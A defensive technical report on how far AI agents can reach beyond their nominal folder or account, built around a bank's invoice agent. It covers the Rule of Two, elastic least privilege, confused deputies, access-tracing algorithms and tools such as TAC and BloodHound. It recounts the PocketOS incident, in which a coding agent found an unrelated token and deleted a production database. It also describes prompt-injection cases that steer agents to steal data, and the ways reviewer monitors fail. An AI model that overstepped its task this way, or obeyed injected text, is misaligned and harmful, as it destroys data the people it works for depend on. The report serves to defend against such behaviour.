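Another model can review the more routine requests. Claude Code's reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or tool results, which makes it harder for the agent, or a malicious file it has read, to influence the review. The reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the test with paid testers. In one incident at Anthropic, a user asked for read-only billing access, and the reviewer blocked the agent's attempt to assign a role with full administrative control.

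An earlier version of the reviewer missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For instance, a request to "clean up" some work doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the work's history. The bank could use such a reviewer to screen requests for extra read access, but the evidence doesn't support letting it approve payments alone.

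### Forbidding a dangerous combination

A fixed policy can settle some requests without relying on anyone's attention at the time. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a simple example. It concerns three properties of an agent's session:

- **Untrusted input:** the agent processes material that an outsider may have written.
- **Sensitive data:** the agent has access to private data or sensitive systems.
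- **An outside channel:** the agent can communicate externally or change something.

An agent should have at most two of these three in one session. If it needs all three, it should work under supervision, such as a person's approval or another reliable check.

The rule is meant to break the chain of events in a prompt injection attack. In Meta's example, a spam email contains instructions for an agent to collect its user's private messages and forward them to the attacker. The attack fails if the agent reads only email from trusted senders, has no access to private messages, or can't send anything to a stranger until a person has checked it.

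The invoice agent reads outsiders' invoices and confidential purchase orders, so it already has two of the properties. Write access to the scripts would add the third, the ability to change something. The policy therefore requires a person to approve the change when a supplier redesigns its invoices. This might happen a few times a year, which is rare enough for the clerk to examine each change properly.

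Meta says the rule supplements least privilege and does not replace it. An agent with only two of the properties can still make mistakes or hold far more access than it needs. The bank also has to recognise every outside channel. An agent can send data out even through a tool that appears only to read web pages, by putting the data in the address it requests.

### Giving the agent a budget

Elastic least privilege, which Parkinson and colleagues proposed in October 2026, adds a way to handle requests that are neither clearly safe nor forbidden. It works as follows:

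1. The agent starts with a baseline, a small set of permissions that it always holds at no cost.
2. The owner sets an envelope, which is the most access the agent can obtain without a change of policy.
3. The organisation's security team lists forbidden combinations, such as Meta's three properties together. Software checks each request against this list first, and no budget can override it.
4. If the request passes, the software calculates a price per minute. The researchers suggest weights of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. The price rises as the session approaches a forbidden combination, and repeated requests raise it further.
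5. The agent receives the permission as a lease, which expires after a set time. It can see the price and return the permission early to save money from its budget.
6. The budget refills steadily. If it can't cover a request, the owner decides. If it runs out, the software withdraws all the extra permissions.

The price depends on this multiplier:

multiplier = 1 / (1 − share of the forbidden combination held)

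The share counts any property that the new permission would add. With one of Meta's three properties, the multiplier is 1 / (1 − 1/3) = 1.5. With two, it is 1 / (1 − 2/3) = 3. With all three, the formula would divide by zero, and the software rejects the request.

Suppose the invoice agent's baseline lets it read only invoices, which count as untrusted input. It then requests a purchase order, which adds sensitive data. Reading has a weight of 1, so this access uses 1 × 3 = 3 units per minute, or 30 units for ten minutes. If the agent next requests write access to the scripts, the software refuses, however many units are available. Giving up access to the purchase order first doesn't help, because the model has already read it, so the software counts sensitive data as present until the session ends.

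This is stricter than Meta's rule in one respect. Meta allows an agent to browse the web, shut off its outside channel and then open private data. The elastic version would deny access to the private data because the session once had an outside channel, even though the agent could no longer use it.

In an illustrative simulation, a coding agent reads a malicious instruction to collect its user's private code and publish it. The agent requests access to one private repository per minute, and the charge against its budget rises from 3.5 to 49.3 units per minute. After eight repositories, the remaining budget can't cover a ninth. The owner then receives one request that grows to cover 22 repositories, instead of 22 separate prompts. The software prevents the theft by refusing the agent's attempt to publish the code, because publishing would complete a forbidden combination.

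Elastic least privilege is a proposal without experimental support. The researchers chose the simulation's settings to illustrate the idea and don't present the output as an empirical result. The experiment with privilege labels tested a related idea, that agents will choose weaker tools if they can see the labels, but it set no budget and enforced nothing. On most models, the labels alone mainly delayed the use of powerful tools.

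The proposal also has weaknesses that an experiment might not remove. The weights are a matter of judgement. A malicious instruction could use up the budget and block legitimate work. A per-minute rate is a poor measure of harm when an agent can disclose a record in seconds, so the researchers recommend forbidding such actions or requiring approval each time. The guarantees also fail if the agent can act by a route the software doesn't monitor, such as the nightly payment job.

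### Sorting the invoice agent's requests

The bank doesn't have to choose one decider for everything. It could divide the agent's requests like this:

| What the agent wants to do | Who or what decides | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Retry an order lookup after a temporary error | The agent | It retries with the access it has |
| Read an older order from the same supplier | The policy | It grants a short lease and records it |
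| Read orders from 40 other suppliers | The policy, then the owner | The budget can't cover this, so the owner receives one combined request |
| Change a matching script | A named employee | The employee reviews the changed lines before the next payment run |
| Read suppliers' bank details | The policy | It refuses, because the task never needs them |

The script change needs particular care, because starting a new session isn't enough if the agent rereads the same invoice and purchase orders. The first session could instead produce a short description of the new layout, such as the name and position of each column. After a program or a person checks that the description contains nothing else, a separate session that has seen neither the invoice nor the orders could edit the script.

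The person who approves a request also needs a reliable explanation of it. Parkinson and colleagues recommend building that explanation from facts that the issuing software holds, such as the task and the permissions requested, because a malicious instruction may have shaped the agent's own explanation.

If the agent keeps requesting the same permission, the owner may want to add it to the baseline. In the elastic proposal, frequent use triggers a review but doesn't justify the change by itself, because a permission the agent needs may still be unsafe to hold all the time. The owner also has to review the additions together, since several reasonable ones can add up to too much access.

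## Why a folder or an account does not bound what an agent can reach

The bank's owners call the invoice agent "limited to one folder and one account", yet a nightly job runs its matching scripts under an account that can approve payments. Similar gaps exist around many folders and accounts, and a short argument explains why:

1. The limit checks only the operations that the agent itself performs.
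2. Something with wider access reads, runs or acts on what the agent produces.
3. That program or person doesn't check whether the agent was entitled to the result.

If all three premises are true, the agent's total reach exceeds its scope. At the bank, the repository checks whether the agent may change a script. The nightly job then runs that script with the job's own wider access, without checking whether the agent may pay anyone.

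The argument applies to one route at a time. An auditor can show that a limit fails by finding just one route on which all three premises are true, but the owners have to find a false premise on every route to show that it works.

### The compiler that overwrote the bills

This problem predates AI agents. *The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 article by Hardy, tells a "nearly true" story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics in its home directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. A customer who had no right to change the billing file named it as the place for the debugging output, and the compiler overwrote it using its own permission.

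Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because it had authority from two sources, the customer and its own directory permission, and no way to specify which one it was using. Restricting where the compiler can write doesn't fix this. It can't refuse to write in other directories, because customers have good reasons to send output there. It can't refuse to write in its home directory either, because someone with legitimate access might ask it to. If it refuses only the billing file, programmers have to update it whenever another sensitive file appears. Tymshare let programs choose between their two authorities for each request, but some applications soon needed more than two.

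Hardy's solution was a capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants the right to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability instead of a file name, and a customer without access to the billing file would have no capability for it.

An AI agent can be the confused deputy, as when an instruction hidden in an invoice gets it to misuse the bank's access. It can also make another program the deputy, as when its script gets the nightly job to misuse the job's payment rights. Capabilities help less with the first case, because the agent has to read the invoice and the text can influence what it does. In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk (2016) gave the first formal definition of freedom from such attacks and related it to information-flow integrity, which concerns whether untrusted input can affect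 trusted results.

### Permission and authority

Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained*, use "permission" for the actions a program may perform on objects it can access directly. They use "authority" for all the effects it may cause, including those it causes through permitted interactions with other programs.

Miller's thesis, *Robust Composition*, illustrates the difference between permission and authority with two users. Bob has no permission to write to a system's password file, but Alice does, and she writes whatever Bob asks her to. Bob therefore has authority to write to the file, though no list of his permissions shows it and nobody has broken a rule. If Alice starts refusing, Bob loses that authority even though no permissions have changed. An agent's total reach likewise depends on what other programs and people do with its work.

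Miller and Shapiro also compare two ways to copy a file on Unix. The "cp" command receives two file names, so it needs access to any file the user might name. The "cat" command can receive two files that are already open, and then needs no other access. In practice, both commands run with all the user's access. An agent that receives an open document instead of a path could likewise do its job without access to the folder.

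Miller and Shapiro say it is unclear whether Saltzer and Schroeder's principle means least permission or least authority, and they call the difference "enormous". An audit requirement should therefore specify which one applies. The invoice agent could pass a test of least permission while failing a test of least authority.

Information can spread in the same indirect way. *The Transfer of Information and Authority in a Protection System* (Bishop and Snyder, 1979) distinguishes *de jure* acquisition, in which a user reads something by direct right, from *de facto* acquisition, in which the user gets the information without necessarily having that right. In the paper's example, Baker can't read Charlie's file, but both can use a shared mailbox. Charlie copies the file into the mailbox, and Baker reads the copy. A third user, Abel, has the right to take over Baker's access rights, so Abel can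 also open the mailbox and read what Charlie may have meant only for Baker. In this model, information moves between files only when a user or program moves it, so an auditor should look for any user or program that reads from the agent's folder and writes elsewhere.

Their analysis assumes that everyone cooperates fully in passing information on, which they call perhaps prudent but not very realistic. Miller and Shapiro object that such worst-case analysis ignores programs written to enforce security. The bank should still make the worst-case assumption about its agent, because outsiders can influence the agent through the text it reads. Miller and Shapiro's objection applies to the nightly job, which is ordinary software whose checks the bank can rely on once somebody has tested them.

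Christodorescu and colleagues list the security principles violated in 11 real attacks on agents. Most of the attacks involved insecure information flow, while only about a third violated least privilege. They chose the attacks to show a variety of weaknesses, so the proportions don't measure how common each weakness is.

### Isolation, human review and input checks

An isolated workspace, such as a container or a virtual machine, restricts both the agent's own operations and every program the agent starts. NIST suggests a tightly controlled container for agents that run on employees' own computers. If the agent deletes everything inside the workspace, the bank can discard it and start again.

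But the agent's work is useful only if it leaves the workspace. Once the bank copies a changed script back to the repository, the nightly job runs it outside the container. Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) describes a similar problem, in which a customer runs someone else's program on confidential data and wants to stop it from passing the data to the program's owner. Forbidding the program to call any other program would prevent any leak, but Lampson considers this rule impractical.

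Lampson also shows that data can escape through a channel the customer needs. For instance, the program's owner has to receive a copy of the bill, and the program could encode confidential data in it. A strict format for bills can reduce the leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but removing it completely takes much more work. An agent's reports pose the same problem, since a polite email to a supplier can contain another supplier's price. Unless the bank runs the language model itself, the text of each file the agent reads also goes to the model's provider. An isolated workspace doesn't close that channel, so the bank has to trust the provider.

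The bank could require an employee to approve each script before the nightly job, which has wider access than the agent, uses it. The limit on the agent would then depend on what the employee notices, and review would work only if the employee looked for effects that the agent has no right to cause. Anthropic's paid testers let most of the clearly dangerous commands through. The bank's employee has more time and fewer changes to read than those testers did, but may check only that the script matches invoices correctly, not whether it could pay the wrong supplier.

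The receiving system could check its input, which would make the third premise false. Most input checks cover only form, such as whether an amount is a number or a script passes its tests. A payment to the wrong supplier can pass them all, just as the billing file's name was valid. The nightly job has to check whether each payment is authorized, for example by rejecting any without a matching purchase order in a database that the agent can't change. That check also has to run outside the agent's script, or the agent could remove it.

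*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* describes a system that hides a high-risk tool, such as one that sends email, until there is evidence of authorisation, such as a confirmed recipient. The protection worked in tests when only trusted steps could create that evidence, but it failed when malicious text could forge it.

### Four ways out of a folder

The first way an agent can reach beyond its folder or account is by writing to a file that another program runs or takes settings from. The bank's matching scripts are one example. Others are spreadsheets with macros, settings files that list commands for a program to run at start-up, and instruction files for other agents. The agent needs only permission to write the file, because the other program runs with its own, wider access.

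Links can also let an agent reach files outside its permitted folder. A link is a folder entry that leads to a file stored elsewhere. If software checks only that a path starts with the permitted folder's name, a link inside that folder passes the check even when the file is outside. Programs with wider access, such as backup software, may also follow a link the agent created. A hard link is more difficult to spot because it gives an existing file a second name and has no separate target to inspect.

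An agent that can only read a folder may still find a credential stored there that gives it access to other systems. Even ordinary text documents may contain keys, according to NIST. The system that accepts the key usually checks whether it is valid, but has no information about the folder limit. If the agent has network access, it may therefore be able to use a key from a read-only folder to change a database.

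The fourth is synchronisation. A cloud drive may copy the agent's files to employees' laptops or to another company, where different programs open them under different accounts. Deletions can spread the same way. Anyone who shares the folder can also add a file for the agent to read.

| Way out of the folder | What an auditor can check | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Another program runs a file or takes settings from it | Which accounts open the folder's files, and what else those accounts can do | Make scripts and settings read-only for the agent, or run them under an account with less access |
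| A link leads outside | Where each link ends, and which files have more than one name | Check the real location when opening the file, or use a workspace that contains only the permitted files |
| A file contains a credential | A scan for keys in current files, old versions and logs | Cancel the key, and store its replacement where the agent can't read it |
| The folder syncs elsewhere | The sync settings, who shares the folder, and where a harmless test file turns up | Sync only a separate folder of approved files, and keep backups that the agent and the sync software can't delete |

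The bank has to cancel the key itself, not just delete the file that contains it, because the key may survive in the repository's history or in somebody's backup.

### Accounts that can do more than their permissions suggest

An account that can change access rights has, in effect, every right it can assign. For example, it might have no access to patient records but be able to add users to the group that does. Parisel (2026) calls this gatekeeping in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* and notes that ordinary permission reviews may not catch it. An auditor should look for permission to edit roles, manage groups, reset passwords or create keys, even if the account can't open any sensitive data. The best fix is to remove these permissions. If the agent's job is to manage access, a person should approve each change, and the system should prevent the agent from assigning sensitive roles. A rule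 against changing its own rights is too narrow, because the agent could assign rights to another account that it can influence.

Automations are harder to see, because the permission that triggers them often looks harmless. In many business systems, a change to a record triggers a workflow that runs under a different account. Suppose the bank's supplier register releases held payments when a supplier's status changes to "approved". An agent that may edit the status can release money, but its permission list shows only "edit supplier records". An auditor can check the list of workflows for the fields that trigger them and the accounts they use, then confirm the effect by changing a record in a test system. The bank could make the status field read-only for the agent, or have the workflow require a separate approval that the agent can't create.

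### A key for web domains that could delete a database

A key may give much more access than its name or purpose suggests. PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental firms, learned this when a coding agent deleted the live production database that its customers used. The AI Incident Database's *PocketOS Production Database Was Reportedly Deleted by Cursor AI Agent* (2026) dates the deletion to 24 April 2026.

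The company's founder, Crane, described the incident the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. According to Crane, an agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a staging environment, which developers use for testing, when it ran into a credential problem. It set out to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It found a Railway token in a file unrelated to the task and used the token to send one request, which deleted the production volume. Crane says this took nine seconds.

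Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab's article for Railway, states that the token was scoped to the whole account, the broadest of four levels. Such a token gives access to everything in every workspace the account belongs to. The task concerned staging, but the token's scope included the production database. Railway's system accepted the request as it would from any automated program with a valid token.

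Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether PocketOS could have used a narrower token. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens couldn't be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replied that Railway offered tokens for a single workspace, project or environment, but admitted that the setup process didn't make the choice obvious. A staging-only token would have protected the production database. But these options limit where a token works, and Abdelwahab doesn't mention any token limited to managing domains. If PocketOS needed to manage the production system's domains, a token limited to production might still have been able to delete the production database.

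They also differ on the backups. Crane reported that the backups disappeared with the volume and that the company restored a three-month-old copy. Railway later recovered all the data. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site. Crane wrote before the recovery, so his post reliably records the disruption but not the final loss.

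Crane also published the agent's "confession", in which the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model generates such an explanation afterwards, when asked, so it is weak evidence of why the agent acted. The token and the request are much better evidence, and both companies agree on them.

Railway now holds deletions requested through this route for 48 hours, as it already did for those made on its website (Railway, *Undoable volume deletes*, 2026). The delay makes a mistake reversible but doesn't reduce what the token can reach. An auditor who finds a key labelled "domains" should check its actual scope with the provider, and the owner should replace it with the narrowest key available. If even that key can delete a database, the owner should keep it out of any file the agent can read.

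### Connected apps and stolen tokens

When a company connects an outside app to its systems, the app usually holds a token that gives it access to them. Anyone who breaks into the app's supplier may be able to use that token. The attack on Drift, an app from the sales-software company Salesloft, shows how far such access can spread. No AI agent is known to have taken part, but an agent that reaches business systems through a connected app creates the same risk.

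Salesloft said that attackers got into its GitHub account between March and June 2025, then entered Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens that connected Drift to its customers' other systems (Infosecurity Magazine, *Salesloft*).

Google found that the attackers used the tokens from 8 to 18 August to export data from many companies' accounts at Salesforce, which stores customer and sales records (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*). The exports included customer accounts, sales opportunities, user details and support cases. The attackers then searched the exported data for passwords, Amazon cloud keys and tokens for Snowflake, a data-storage service. The attacks affected up to 700 customers, according to CPO Magazine's *Hackers Steal OAuth Tokens via Salesloft Drift Integrations*.

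Drift's tokens gave access to Salesforce records, but a password in a support case could open a system the company had never connected to Drift. Google saw the attackers look for such secrets, though its report doesn't establish how many they used.

One account limit did hold. On 9 August the attackers used tokens for Drift's email connection to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Larsen and colleagues state that the attackers could have reached only the accounts at each company that somebody had connected to Drift. Any passwords in that mail could still have given them further access.

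Employees can also connect apps that their company never bought. In 2026 the software company Context.ai disclosed that an attacker had apparently used a stolen token to enter the Google Workspace of Vercel, a web-hosting company. Context.ai said Vercel was not its customer (The Hacker News, 2026). According to a Trend Micro timeline based on both companies' bulletins, the token opened one Vercel employee's account. From there, the attacker moved into Vercel's internal systems and began listing customers' environment variables, settings that often contain keys.

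Such a connection would not appear in a register of approved suppliers, so the auditor needs the list of connected apps from the workspace itself, with each app's scopes and the person who approved it. The company can require an administrator's approval for new apps, revoke unused tokens, use proof of possession where the remaining apps support it, and remove passwords from ordinary records.

### When the limit does hold

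Lampson's rules for confining a program show what a reliable limit requires. The program must not keep information from one use to the next. Any program it calls that the customer doesn't trust must be confined in the same way. The customer must be able to determine what the confined program puts into outputs such as the bill.

For an AI agent, a folder or account limit holds when all these conditions are true:

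- The system checks the real file or record at the moment of use, and applies the same limit to every program the agent starts.
- The agent can't change the limit, assign access rights or use any credential outside its scope.
- Every program or person that acts on the agent's output either has no wider access or checks the agent's entitlement against evidence that the agent can't alter.
- The owner has fixed where the output can go and what form it can take.
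- Each run starts without files or memory from earlier runs.
- The owner trusts whoever runs the model and the isolated workspace with the data.

The bank could meet these conditions for an agent that only checks invoices. A separate program would copy one supplier's invoices and orders into a new workspace with no keys and no network connection except to the model. For each invoice, the agent could return only "match", "mismatch" or "unsure", and the program would reject anything else. Payments would depend on the bank's own comparison of the invoice with the order, so tricking the agent into answering "match" with a malicious invoice would not release money.

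Some information could still leave the workspace through the answers. Choosing one of three answers for an invoice can convey log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, so the answers for 100 invoices could convey about 158 bits. That is enough for roughly 20 characters of ordinary text, which could include a password. The bank should therefore show the answers only to employees who may already see the invoices and orders.

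An auditor could not accept "limited to one folder" as an accurate description of the agent that edits matching scripts as long as the nightly job runs those scripts with payment rights and no independent check.

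## Tracing indirect reach and closing it

To find out what the invoice agent can affect, the bank has to follow the agent's work from one program to the next. A short algorithm does this:

```
actors     = the agent
can_read   = everything the agent can read
can_change = everything the agent can change

repeat:
    for each program, account or other agent P not yet in actors:
        if P reads or runs anything in can_change,
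        or takes requests from anything in actors:
            add P to actors
            add everything P can read to can_read
            add everything P can change to can_change
until a full pass adds nothing

total reach = can_read and can_change together
```

If something in `can_read` contains a working credential, the bank also adds whatever that credential allows. If an actor can assign access rights, the bank adds every right it could assign. The bank may leave a program out only if the program checks each request against evidence that the agent can't alter, and the bank should record that reason.

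The lists can only grow, and the bank has a limited number of programs and resources, so the loop always ends. Checking the programs in a different order gives the same result.

### From three resources to seven

The invoice agent can change the matching scripts and read purchase orders. Suppose that it can also save notes in the invoice folder, which gives it direct access to three resources. Three programs extend its reach:

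- The nightly job approves payments by writing to the ledger. It can also read payroll, and it saves reports in the invoice folder.
- The payment service pays whatever the ledger shows as approved, using the account from which the bank pays its suppliers.
- A sync program copies the folder to a portal where suppliers log in.

| Step | Program added | Why | New resources | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
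| Start | The agent | | Folder, scripts, purchase orders | 3 |
| 1 | Nightly job | It runs the scripts | Ledger, payroll | 5 |
| 2 | Sync program | It reads the folder | Supplier portal | 6 |
| 3 | Payment service | It reads the ledger | Payment account | 7 |
| 4 | None | | None | 7 |

The bank should keep the routes as well as the total of seven, because the total includes both payroll and the portal but doesn't show that payroll data could reach the portal. A changed script could make the job read payroll and save a report of everyone's salary in the folder, and the sync program would then show the report to suppliers on the portal.

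Records of who delegated access to whom would not show any of this, because nobody gave the agent authority over the nightly job. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend keeping two graphs, one of who passed authority to whom and one of where content comes from and where it can go. The link from the agent to the job appears only in the second graph.

This map leaves out people, such as the clerk who also reads the folder. If the bank added the clerk as an actor, the map would include everything the clerk's account can do, although a note in the folder could cause very little of it. The bank could instead add only what clerks do in response to the agent's notes, such as telling a supplier that a payment is on its way.

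### Choosing which links to cut

The bank can remove a link from the map and run the algorithm again to see what a repair would achieve.

| Repair | What drops out of reach | Resources left |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the job's access to payroll | Payroll | 6 |
| Stop the outward sync | Supplier portal | 6 |
| Make the payment service require an independent approval | Payment account | 6 |
| Let the job run only reviewed scripts | Ledger, payroll, payment account | 4 |
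| Let the job run only reviewed scripts, and stop the outward sync | Ledger, payroll, payment account, supplier portal | 3 |

Reviewing the scripts removes the most indirect reach because the agent can reach the ledger and payroll only through the job, and the payment account only through the ledger.

To enforce the review, the bank could store a fingerprint of each approved script in a list that the agent can't change. Before running a script, the job would compare its fingerprint with the list and refuse to run it if there was no match. The check would also have to cover any other code that the script loads, or the agent could change that code instead.

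This repair works only if the reviewer notices harmful changes. The approved scripts must also take the payee and the price from the purchase-order database, which the agent can only read, because the agent can write to the folder that holds the invoices. Even then, a false invoice might cause the bank to pay for a genuine order too early, and the bank has to decide whether it can accept that risk. The repair also takes up an employee's time for each change and delays invoice matching after a supplier redesigns its invoices.

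Stopping the sync works only if nothing else copies the folder outside the bank. Suppliers would also stop seeing the reports, unless someone publishes approved ones from a separate folder. Having the agent save its notes somewhere else may be less disruptive. If the job also runs only reviewed scripts, the agent could not put anything in the invoice folder, so it could not reach the portal even with the sync running. Moving the notes achieves nothing without the review, because a changed script could still make the job save a file in the folder. The bank also has to trace which programs read the notes in their new location.

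If the matching scripts don't need payroll, the bank only has to check that nothing else under the same account uses it before removing the job's access. The bank should remove this access even if it reviews every script, because doing so limits the damage from any harmful change the reviewer misses. An independent approval protects the money, but the agent could still falsify the ledger.

A ban on dangerous combinations of actions, such as Muruaga's, covers only one session, so it doesn't stop the agent from acting through the nightly job. The job runs under its own account, hours after the agent has finished, so a rule against the agent both editing a script and making a payment would never apply.

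Another of Muruaga's checks is more useful here. Before the session starts, the user declares which resources and actions the task involves, and the system refuses or flags anything else. In tests, this cut the success rate of data-destruction attacks from 38.6% to 4.0% and of data-manipulation attacks from 90.5% to 12.1%. If a clerk declares only invoice checking, the agent can't edit scripts in that session, so it can reach the job through them only on the few days when a script needs to change.

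### Why no general method gives an exact map

The algorithm always gives an answer because it treats each program's access as fixed and assumes that the program will use all of it for whoever supplies its input. In real systems, programs also create accounts and pass on rights, often under conditions. No general method can determine exactly where a right might end up in such a system.

*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) proved this. The paper represents a system as a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each resource, and rights in the cells. A command checks for certain rights and, if they are present, can add or delete rights, rows and columns. A right leaks if some sequence of commands could put it in a cell that didn't contain it before.

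Their proof makes such a table imitate a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape:

1. Each row stands for one cell of the tape.
2. The rights in the table record the symbol in each cell, the machine's position and its current state.
3. Each command carries out one move of the machine.
4. A particular right appears in the table only if the machine reaches its final state.

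No algorithm can determine, for every Turing machine, whether it will reach its final state, so none can determine, for every system, whether a right can leak.

The question can still be settled for particular systems. Harrison and colleagues give an algorithm for systems in which each command performs a single operation. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, found an error in the proof of how hard that case is. Such systems are unrealistically simple, because a program couldn't create a file and become its owner in one command. The question is also decidable if programs can't create anything, but the calculation is probably too slow for a large system.

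Harrison and colleagues also advise removing reliable people from the table before testing for leaks. The bank's head of IT can give anyone access to anything, so a map that included this person as a possible link could show every agent reaching everything. The bank should record whom it left out, because the map is then accurate only if the agent cannot trick those people.

The take-grant model allows only a few fixed rules, so the answer can be computed quickly. It represents users, programs and files as points in a graph, joined by links that show rights. If Ann has a "take" right over Bob, she can take any right he holds. If she has a "grant" right over him, she can give him any right she holds. Users can also create new points and remove rights.

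When two users cooperate, rights can travel in either direction along a take or grant link between them. The test can therefore look for suitable chains of links instead of trying every sequence of commands. The method in Lipton and Snyder (1977), *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security*, runs in time proportional to the size of the graph, even if users can create any number of new points.

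Bishop's *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model* describes an equally fast test for theft, in which someone obtains a right without any holder giving it away. Bishop assumes that any information transfer that could happen has happened, because the graph records rights but not whether anyone used them.

Take and grant links can't carry conditions, so the bank couldn't show that an account may grant access to payroll only after a manager approves. If it draws the link anyway, the map overstates the account's reach. If it leaves the link out, it is relying on the manager to control that access. Still, the doctoral thesis *Practical Take-Grant Systems* reports that an extended version of the model can find security flaws in existing systems.

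Overstating reach is safer for the bank than understating it. Someone has to investigate each extra link and record why it doesn't work, but if the bank leaves out a program, nobody will look for the route through it and that route will stay open.

### Tools for cloud accounts and company directories

One person can trace three programs by hand, but a large company may have thousands of accounts. Several tools trace privileges automatically, mostly for Amazon's cloud service, AWS.

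AWS's own tool, IAM Access Analyzer, starts from a resource and identifies who can open it. According to AWS's *Understand how IAM Access Analyzer findings work*, it evaluates the policies attached to accounts and resources together with the limits set for the whole organisation. In June 2025, AWS added findings about access from inside the organisation, which it recommends as evidence for audits (AWS, 2025). These would show a bank who can read its payroll files, but only under the current policies. An account that can't open those files today may be able to gain access by changing a policy, or by changing the code of a program that can open them.

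*CloudLens* (Kazdagli, Tiwari and Kumar, 2024) searches for attacks that take several steps. In its example, an attacker controls an account that can write to a store of sensitive data and can also take on a role that manages encryption keys. Neither permission looks like a means of extortion, but together they let the attacker encrypt the data with a key the company doesn't control. The researchers proved that this kind of search is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. They still ran their tool on 14 real AWS configurations from commercial organisations, and it found kinds of attack that an existing tool, PMapper, could not.

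Hu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *TAC*, a paper revised in 2026, use a method much like the algorithm above. They reviewed more than 14,000 AWS operations and found five ways for an account to gain permissions:

- It asks AWS to give it more permissions.
- It gets another service to change someone's permissions.
- It joins a group or takes on a role that has them.
- It changes code that runs with another account's permissions.
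- It creates or resets another account's credentials.

Their tool, TAC, passes permissions along these links until nothing changes. This is simpler than finding the easiest attack, and TAC took less than 40 seconds on a real configuration with 251 users, roles and services and 27,939 connections. The researchers compared it with three other tools on cases that all contained a route to a forbidden permission.

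| Tool | How it searches | Missed in 500 synthetic cases | Missed in 31 public cases | Missed in 2 real cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAC | Follows all five kinds of link | 0% | 0% | None |
| PMapper | Follows which users and roles can act as others | 12% | 29% | Both |
| Pacu | Looks for 21 known patterns | 20% | 32% | Both |
| Cloudsplaining | Looks for a similarly small set of patterns | 26% | 39% | Both |

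The researchers built both TAC and the synthetic cases, which may favour TAC, but it also found every route in the public set, which they didn't write. Two real cases are too few for a reliable rate. Each had a route of at least five steps, and tools that look for fixed patterns do worst on routes that long. According to Hu and colleagues, PMapper also misses every route that depends on changing another program's code, as the invoice agent's route to the ledger does.

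Another version of TAC is for outside auditors whose clients won't share a full configuration. The client reveals some of its accounts, and the tool then sends the client questions about whether particular accounts hold particular permissions, which the client may refuse to answer. With up to 100 questions, this version missed 27% of the synthetic cases, about as many as Cloudsplaining missed with the full configuration.

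BloodHound, from the security company SpecterOps, covers more systems. It began with Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing company accounts, and now also maps GitHub and several other services. In *Expanding attack path management to the AI frontier*, Kohler (2026) announced test versions for AWS and for the identities that Microsoft gives to agents. In one of Kohler's examples, an account in a development environment can't administer the live system, but it can change a function that runs under a more powerful role. That role can take on another, which reaches the live system. BloodHound shows the whole chain and looks for a choke point, a link whose removal breaks many routes, as the script review does at the bank.

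BloodHound also records when an agent acts as someone else. SpecterOps' *Introducing Attack Path Management for Entra Agents in BloodHound Enterprise* (2026) describes an agent that uses the credentials of the employee who built it. A junior colleague who is only allowed to send the agent requests can then act with the builder's access. A configuration review would show who can use the agent and what its builder can do, but someone would still have to connect the two facts to trace the colleague's indirect access.

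Kohler is SpecterOps' chief product officer. The announcement gives no figures for how many routes BloodHound misses, but according to it, the tool can follow a route between platforms only where it models the connecting links.

Other tools map the agent's own software. *AgentFlow* (2026) describes one that reads an agent's code and maps how its prompts, tools and sub-agents connect. The map shows possible routes rather than those a particular run took. *FAVA* (2026) uses a solver to check whether a permission graph breaks any of the organisation's rules. The guarantee covers only the recorded graph, so a check on an incomplete graph can miss violations. New information about where sensitive data flows can reveal more violations but never remove one.

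The invoice agent's routes pass through a shared folder, a code repository, a job scheduler, a ledger and a supplier portal. BloodHound's coverage of GitHub might help with the repository, but Kohler doesn't mention ledgers or supplier portals. The bank would have to add those links by hand from the scheduler's list of jobs, the sync program's settings and the logs showing which accounts open files in the folder.

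### Parisel's theory of least autonomy

When a company has many agents, a complete map may contain more links than anyone can review. Parisel proposes a way to select the most serious links. If one agent can write to a location that another can read, the first may be able to influence the second. Two agents that can message each other count as linked in both directions, because a reply can also carry an instruction.

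Parisel then measures how far apart the linked agents' permissions lie in the company. The company forms a tree, with the whole company at depth 0, its main divisions at depth 1 and their departments at depth 2. For two different resources:

distance = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

D is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources. F ranges from 1 to 2, depending on how sensitive the more sensitive resource is.

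In Parisel's example, Finance and Engineering both belong to a division called Operations. For two sensitive resources, one in each, D is 1 and F is 1.75, so the distance is 1.75 × 1/8 = 0.21875. A resource in Operations and one in the Corporate division share only the company as a whole, so D is 0 and the distance is 1.75 × 1/2 = 0.875. Each extra level of depth divides the distance by four, while F can at most double it, so a change in sensitivity can never offset a one-level change in depth.

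The strength of a link through a shared location is the greatest distance between anything the first agent can write and anything the second can read. For agents that message each other, the calculation includes all their permissions. A link stays on the map only if its strength is at least a threshold chosen by whoever sets the company's security policy. Parisel's example uses a threshold of 0.21875, which keeps links that span Finance and Engineering.

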